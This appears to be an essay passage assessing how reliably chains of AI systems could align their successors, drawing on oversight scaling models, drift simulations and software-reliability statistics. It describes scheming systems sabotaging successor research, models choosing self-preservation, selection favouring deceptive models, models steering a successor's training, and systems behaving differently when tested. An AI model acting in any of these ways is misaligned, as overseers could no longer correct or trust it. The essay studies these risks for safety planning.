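Ryan Greenblatt sets stricter conditions in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. By deferring, he means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The systems must not be scheming, and they must work faithfully and well on problems whose answers are hard to check. They also need good judgment where there is little feedback. Their alignment has to last through the equivalent of decades of human work, with vast numbers of copies working at once.

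Greenblatt thinks that the first systems, even if imperfect, will make their successors wiser and better aligned as long as they are good enough to begin with. He calls this situation a "Basin of Good Deference". He recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme. Given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other dangers, he guesses that the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

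That figure leaves out the chance of getting a good start. Greenblatt says avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty, and he mostly assumes developers have dealt with it separately. If the chance of a good start were 50%, the plan's overall chance of success would be about 45%. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it would be to reach. He also guesses that getting a system to work safely for a month is harder than extending that month to a decade.

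### Why later links depend on the first

Bowkis and colleagues say the plan requires that Agent 0, the first system, isn't scheming, because otherwise it could sabotage the research on its successors. Unless later systems can fix Agent 0's faults, the plan's chance of success can't exceed the chance that Agent 0 is aligned.

One commenter on Clymer's essay objected that it assumes a solution to the alignment problem to get the first system, and that a system that is not yet dangerous isn't necessarily aligned. Even if the first system is aligned, alignment may be lost at each link, where one system aligns the next. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each link, it has a 67% chance of surviving 20 links and less than a 50% chance of surviving 35.

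The same commenter doubted that the links are alike. Solving today's problem of models that invent answers might not help much with sycophancy. Similarly, programmers who fix one security hole after another don't end up with perfectly secure software, because each new feature can add more holes.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticises an older version of the basin argument, made by Paul Christiano. He argued that a *corrigible* AI, one that accepts correction, would want its successors to be even more corrigible, so small errors in the first system would shrink. The essay compares this process to designing a cargo ship by testing it on a lake. The builders can fix the leaks they find there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they also need to understand how the ocean differs from the lake. An AI that helps with its own design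 would also be guessing about conditions it hasn't met.

The essay concludes that this route to safe AI is almost certain to fail. Its main evidence is a list of hidden flaws that could survive testing. The essay concedes that looking for such flaws can lead people to overestimate the risk. The ship comparison is strongest if developers make one large jump into new conditions. Clymer's plan is meant to avoid such a jump, so the disagreement is partly about whether small steps in ability always bring small changes in conditions.

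The whole chain can also share an error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all support the safety of the next agent but rely on the same unproven assumption. If later generations keep relying on it, the risk from that assumption hardly depends on the number of links, as with any common cause of failure. If the assumption is false, every link fails, and later assessments are unlikely to reveal the error.

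### A few large steps or many small ones

Smaller steps make each link easier but add more links. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this trade-off with the Elo ratings that chess players use. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, then:

Chance that oversight succeeds = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. If the overseen system is 400 points ahead, the chance is 9%.

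Suppose the final system is D points more capable in general than the first overseer. Overseeing may be easier than defeating oversight, so let A be the overseer's advantage, in points, over a system of equal general ability. If the developers cross the gap in n equal steps, and general ability helps both sides equally, the chance that every step succeeds is:

P = [1/(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

For a gap of 400 points, the model gives:

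| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 82% | 80% |

With a 300-point advantage and a single step, the overseer is effectively 100 points behind. With two steps, each overseer faces a system 200 points more capable, so it is effectively 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time. Both steps succeed 41% of the time. Adding a third step raises each step's chance of success to 72% but lowers the chance that all the steps succeed.

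An overseer with a 300-point advantage has an 85% chance of success against a system of equal general ability, so even an extremely small step would succeed only 85% of the time. Without any advantage, every step has less than a 50% chance of success, however small it is, so splitting the gap into more steps only lowers the chance that the whole plan succeeds.

When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the gap, or two for a 400-point gap and 11 or 12 for a 2,000-point gap. But choosing the right number of steps usually matters less than increasing the advantage. Even with the best number of steps, the overseer needs an advantage of about 710 points to reach a 90% target across a 400-point gap, and about 1,120 points to reach a 99% target.

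Engels and colleagues used ratings from four tests of oversight with existing AI models to estimate the chance of success across a 400-point gap. The estimates ranged from about 9% to about 52%.

An overseer who guessed at random would succeed half the time in the test that produced the best result, so that result is less encouraging than it looks. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They note that in practice one step could affect another, which could make errors grow or shrink. The tests were simplified, and the opposing models were instructed to defeat oversight, so the results may not carry over to systems that developers have tried to align.

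Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a chain of models, though on chess puzzles rather than alignment. They started with a small model that solved 6.9% of the puzzles and used its answers to train larger models. The largest model solved 44.1% when the small model taught it directly, and 48.2% when each model taught the next larger one.

Checking the teacher's answers seems to have been important. The researchers used a separate program to select the most trustworthy ones, and without it the chain beat the single jump by only one percentage point, 39.1% to 38.1%. The program was trained on puzzles with known answers, but developers have no comparable answer key for whether a new AI system is aligned.

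### Whether faults accumulate

The Engels model treats every failed step as final. In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined what might happen when developers change AI systems many times but can remove some of the faulty systems. Under their *Alignment Drift Hypothesis*, an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers keep selecting systems that look aligned by fixed, unreliable measures.

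In a simulation of 10,000 AI agents that all began aligned but differed in how likely they were to drift and how easily developers could detect it, alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The agents that drifted quickly dropped out first, so the remaining ones drifted more slowly. This is another way the hazard rate can fall.

A logarithmic decline is much slower than the decline from a constant risk per step. Suppose 95% of agents are still aligned after ten steps. If each tenfold increase in steps lowers the share by another five percentage points, 90% are aligned after 100 steps and 85% after 1,000. With a constant risk per step, 60% would be aligned after 100 steps and 0.6% after 1,000.

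The simulated decline was much faster when few of the original agents were slow to drift. The result also depends on having a population to select from, because a single line of successors has no better-behaved agents to replace a faulty one. Removing a faulty agent helps only if it hasn't already done irreversible harm.

The researchers also ran a small experiment. They further trained two language models and tested whether the models would choose self-preservation over obeying the law. One model hardly changed. The other became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, and the researchers called the results inconclusive. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless, but they still consider it plausible.

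Selection can also favour deceptive systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own descendants while people decide which ones receive computing power. If deceiving people helps a system get computing power, deception spreads. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures instead of human judgment. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well. Only a combination of improving evaluators and tests that adapted to the models produced significant gains on all three of the study's measures.

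AI systems may also need continuing incentives to stay aligned. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which alignment that people establish while they control AI systems can erode rapidly once that control ends, unless people keep rewarding the aligned systems. The results depend on assumptions about what selection rewards, so they identify conditions to avoid but can't show how quickly real systems would change.

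### Experiments across model generations

Experiments in 2026 found that some faults grew, some traits faded and some values stayed much the same. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report the clearest case of a growing fault. Models repeatedly retrained on their own safe outputs became steadily more misaligned. The models kept their mathematical ability, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the problem.

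In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a trait faded as it passed from one model to the next. They trained a model to favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. They repeated this for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, its immediate successors in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the first step, the rate fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value per generation.

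It is good if a harmful trait fades in this way, but a helpful one might fade too. Vo and colleagues started each generation from the same original model, which may have helped to dilute the trait. They also found that when they removed the model's usual standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still showed the trait. They describe a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues, in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady.

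In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among their stated values, even in a run with more than 100 revisions. But Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not the models' behavior, and the models couldn't change their own internal settings.

In a real successor chain, an AI system might influence its successor's training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested models trained to see themselves as a particular thing, such as their goal or their model family. When they could choose the mix of self-concepts in a successor's training data, they raised the share of their own to half in 67% to 88% of responses. The researchers had trained these self-concepts into the models on purpose, but the result suggests that a system with a fault might deliberately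 pass it on.

### Telling accumulation from repair

If each of 20 generations has a 99% chance of staying aligned and no fault is ever repaired, the last one is aligned 82% of the time. Now suppose that an aligned system still has a 1% chance of producing a faulty successor, but a faulty system has some chance of producing a repaired one. After many generations, the chance that the current system is aligned settles at:

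Repair chance ÷ (repair chance + fault chance)

| What happens to faults | Aligned after 20 generations | Aligned after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody repairs them | 82% | 37% |
| Each generation has a 10% chance of repairing them | 92% | 91% |
| Each generation has a 50% chance of repairing them | 98% | 98% |
| Nobody repairs them, and the risk of a new one grows by a tenth each generation | 56% | 0% |

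Repair lets the chain go on almost indefinitely, much as checking and retrying makes a single step more reliable. But it doesn't change how often faults first appear. In 18% of 20-generation chains, at least one system is faulty, even if a later one is sound. If a third of the faults did irreversible harm before anyone repaired them, about 6% of the chains would end in disaster.

Developers could test whether repair happens by running many chains of different lengths. Without repair, the share of chains that end with an aligned system should keep falling, from 82% after 20 generations to 67% after 40. With a 50% chance of repair, that share should stay near 98%. In 50 chains of 20 generations, developers would expect about nine to end with a misaligned system if there is no repair, and about one if there is.

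Plans in which each AI system aligns or oversees the next would need to compare each generation with the first, not only with the one before it. *SAHOO* (2026) does this when it measures how far a self-improving model has drifted. If each generation lost 1% of some desirable quality, every comparison with the previous generation might look acceptable, but about 18% would be gone after 20 generations.

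A more direct test would be to plant a known fault in an early system and count how often its successors remove it. Developers would have to examine the successors' internal activity as well as their behaviour, since the owl experiment found that a trait can disappear from one and remain in the other. They could safely plant faults only in systems too weak to do serious harm, and the measured repair rate might not hold for stronger systems that try to preserve their faults.

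## Whether a step can be shown to be reliable enough

A step may be reliable enough without anyone being able to show it. Suppose a chemical plant installs a valve that would fail only once in 10,000 gas leaks, and it works in the first 20. A much worse valve that failed once in 100 leaks would still have an 82% chance of working in all 20, so the managers can't yet tell which kind they have. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes a system's actual chance of failing, which is generally unknown, from the chance an assessor can calculate from the evidence. Planners have to rely on the assessor's figure.

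### The rule of three

The simplest evidence of reliability is a series of trials without a failure. If a step fails with chance q, then n independent trials all succeed with chance (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so:

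q ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of 300-trial tests would end without a failure.

| Reliability to be shown | Failures allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 99.6% | 1 in 250 | about 750 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
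| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 99.9999999% | 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

In a 24-step plan with an overall reliability target of 90%, each step must be about 99.6% reliable. Every step needs its own trials, because a sensor's record is no evidence about a valve. If 24 teams each had to show that their own step was reliable enough, they would need a total of about 18,000 trials without failures.

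A step that only just meets the requirement will probably fail this test. A step that is exactly 99.6% reliable has a 5% chance of getting through 750 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a step would have to fail only about once in 7,100 attempts. The team could allow one failure if it ran about 1,190 trials, or two if it ran about 1,570.

Showing that the whole plan meets a 90% target takes far fewer trials. About 30 clean runs of the complete plan, meaning runs without a failure, are enough. So are 30 clean trials of each of the 24 steps, or 720 in total. If the steps' chances of failing added up to more than 10%, there would be at least a 95% chance of a failure somewhere in those 720 trials. These trials provide little information about any single step, and a strict overall target is still hard to demonstrate. If the plan may fail only once in 10,000 uses, each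 step needs about 30,000 clean trials. A similar shortage of trials leaves the 99% time horizon of AI agents uncertain.

### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation regulators' limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far beyond what ordinary testing can demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied a similar requirement to a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

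Software fails when an unusual input triggers a bug in its design, not because it wears out, so programmers improve it by finding and removing bugs. Butler and Finelli asked whether engineers could extrapolate from this improvement instead of waiting for failures. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

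Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing and repair improve a program more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures usually appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one set of test data, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

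Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing none. They might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

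Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than expected if the versions failed independently. Experiments like this can reveal dependence between versions, but they can't show that versions are independent enough to meet an extreme reliability target.

Testing works better for systems that seldom act and are quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing could be expected to reveal a failure at the required level. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether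 the program that checks the answers is correct.

### What knowledge of the design can add

Some complex systems have turned out to be extremely reliable. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers could see this from the records of many switches in use, but they would have needed other evidence to establish it before anyone used the switches.

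Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a clean record should convince someone who starts with no knowledge of a system. If it has run for a time T without failing, then:

Chance of no failure during a further time t = T/(T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have a 99% chance of running for one year without a failure, it would already have to have run for 99 years without one.

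Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have changed only a small part of a trusted design, or kept the system simple enough to understand fully. Such knowledge can justify more confidence than the tests alone, but when the target is extreme, most of the confidence has to come from that knowledge. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who needs an even chance that a system will last a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, must already believe the chance is nearly even before the test begins.

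A development team's past successes also add less than people might expect. If a method has produced n products and all met their targets, someone who knew nothing else about the method should give the next one this chance:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Under the formula, ten successes out of ten give a 92% chance that the next product will succeed, and reaching 99.6% takes 248 successes without a failure. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

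By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wanted to put more emphasis on the chance that a program has no faults at all. Careful design and checking are evidence that programmers have avoided mistakes, but they don't support any particular failure rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a program is perfect and a 10% chance that it has a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance that it is perfect rises above 99%. If the fault would appear only once in a million uses, the same tests leave that chance at about 90%.

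Littlewood and John Rushby apply the idea to a system with a backup. A complex main system might fail once in 1,000 uses, while a much simpler backup has a 99% chance of being perfect. If the assessor's doubts about the two are unrelated, they fail together at most once in about 100,000 uses. Showing this by testing would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

### What driverless cars have shown

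Driverless cars are an unusually good test of these arguments because they repeat the same task over enormous distances. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Using the reasoning behind the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, at the 95% level, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

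That is the minimum, because it allows no deaths. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could demonstrate safety before the cars were in wide use, and a fleet of 100,000 would already be in wide use.

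Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes that caused | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| A serious or fatal injury | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

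The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's figures come from its own analysis, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research organisation, found nearly the same thing. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker, although the total distance is close to 275 million miles. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. If each crash counts as one death, Waymo would need a total of about 580 million miles, with no further deaths, to pass the test that 275 million miles without a death would have passed. Two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with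 a true rate anywhere from about a sixth of the 2013 human average to five times that average.

Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher whom Zipper interviewed, noted that one death per 64 million miles is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. That comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo, because it divides the deaths in collisions between a Waymo and a human driver by Waymo's miles alone, while the national figures include the miles of both cars in a collision. Raifman and Waymo both agreed that Waymo had driven too few miles for a clear conclusion. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that reaching one would take about two billion miles.

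The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same kinds of crash cause both. But this evidence is indirect, and the record applies only to similar conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities have had little snow. The comparison also combines results from many versions of the software. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a new version could be more dangerous than the old one. The old miles are still some evidence, because the versions have features in common, but counting them in full assumes that the update did no harm.

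Jones quotes Strigini, who agrees with Kalra and Paddock that it takes a long time to establish safety from mileage alone. Strigini adds that developers also have evidence from before the cars went into service, but that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the earlier evidence justified.

### Steps that have no record

A step taken only once can't build up a track record. When developers first rely on an AI system that they could not shut down, for example, they will have no earlier attempts to count. They can count similar steps instead, but their estimate will depend on which steps they consider similar. Suppose a team has safely released 50 AI systems, including five about as large as the next one but none as capable. The formula for past successes gives the next release a 98% chance of being safe if all 50 count, 86% if only the five do, and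 50% if none do. The 50% reflects only the lack of any relevant record.

The same difficulty arises when a familiar step takes place under new conditions. Engineers can often test a mechanical part under more strain than it will meet in use. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes should also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such safety margin, because particular combinations of events cause its failures and there may be no single kind of strain to increase. If an AI system can also tell when people are testing it, even a very long record of good behaviour in tests may not predict how it behaves outside them.

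Planners can sometimes reduce the number of untested steps by rehearsing part of the plan. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew to the moon and took the landing craft down to about 15 kilometres above the surface before returning. When Apollo 11 attempted to land two months later, astronauts had already carried out most of the journey, and the main untested steps were the final descent, the work on the surface and the take-off. Rehearsal is less useful when the danger comes from the one step that people can't safely practise.

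### When the calculation may be wrong

If planners can't test a step often enough, they may calculate its reliability from theory or from tests of its parts. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) argued in *Probing the Improbable* that a very low calculated risk can be much less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation might contain a mistake. They discussed the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. The full chance of disaster is:

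P(disaster) = P(calculation right) × P(disaster if right) + P(calculation wrong) × P(disaster if wrong)

Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, about 1,000 times the calculated risk. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Checking the argument, or finding a separate argument for the same conclusion, would help much more.

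This doesn't show that the disaster is likely, because the result depends on the probability someone would give the disaster if the calculation turned out to be worthless. That probability is often the hardest number to estimate. If there were other good reasons to put it at one in a million, the total risk would be only about two in a billion.

The same problem affects ordinary steps with less extreme targets. Suppose an analyst calculates that a step is 99.99% reliable, but there is a 2% chance of a serious mistake in the analysis, in which case the step works only 80% of the time. Its overall reliability is:

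0.98 × 0.9999 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 99.59%

Even if the analyst had calculated that the step could never fail, its overall reliability would be only 99.6%. A few tests can remove much of the doubt about the calculation. If the step worked only 80% of the time, it would have about a 1% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. After 20 clean trials, the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation falls from 2% to about 0.02%, and the step's overall reliability rises to about 99.985%. Without the calculation, the same trials could show only that the failure rate was below about 15%, by the rule of three. They are more useful here because the calculation was already probably right, and the trials only have to rule out a large mistake in it.

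### What a machine-checked proof can show

For some software, engineers can replace testing with a mathematical proof. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, but a proof can show that the program's answer is correct for all of them. A *machine-checked* proof is one that another program has checked line by line.

Such proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. A proof also establishes only what it states. If engineers prove that a program that does one thing at a time can't crash because of a memory error on any input up to a certain size, they haven't shown that it can't crash on larger inputs or for other reasons.

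The proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. A program that never has a memory error can also still give the wrong answer. To use the proof in a safety plan, engineers have to check that it establishes the property the plan needs and that the program will run only under the conditions it covers.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini raised two concerns about proofs. A proof could contain errors, though machine checking greatly reduces that danger. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description might not match reality. For example, the processor might have a fault, or whoever wrote the description might have forgotten a situation that occurs in use. Littlewood and Strigini thought at the time that no problem was small and well understood enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance.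 In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false in practice. Such a record would help engineers decide how much of the failure budget to reserve for mistakes in the description.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if the system's design lends itself to it. In the gas-leak plan, engineers could write a small, separate program whose only job is to send a closing signal whenever the sensor reports gas, and prove that it always does so. The program's share of the failure budget could then be close to zero. The sensor might still miss the gas and the valve might still jam, so those steps would need physical tests.

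For many steps in a plan to control advanced AI, nobody has a precise statement of what to prove. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, but they have no comparable definition of an AI system that gives honest advice or has no hidden goal. A proof could therefore establish only some narrower property, such as that the system can't send data outside a particular computer.
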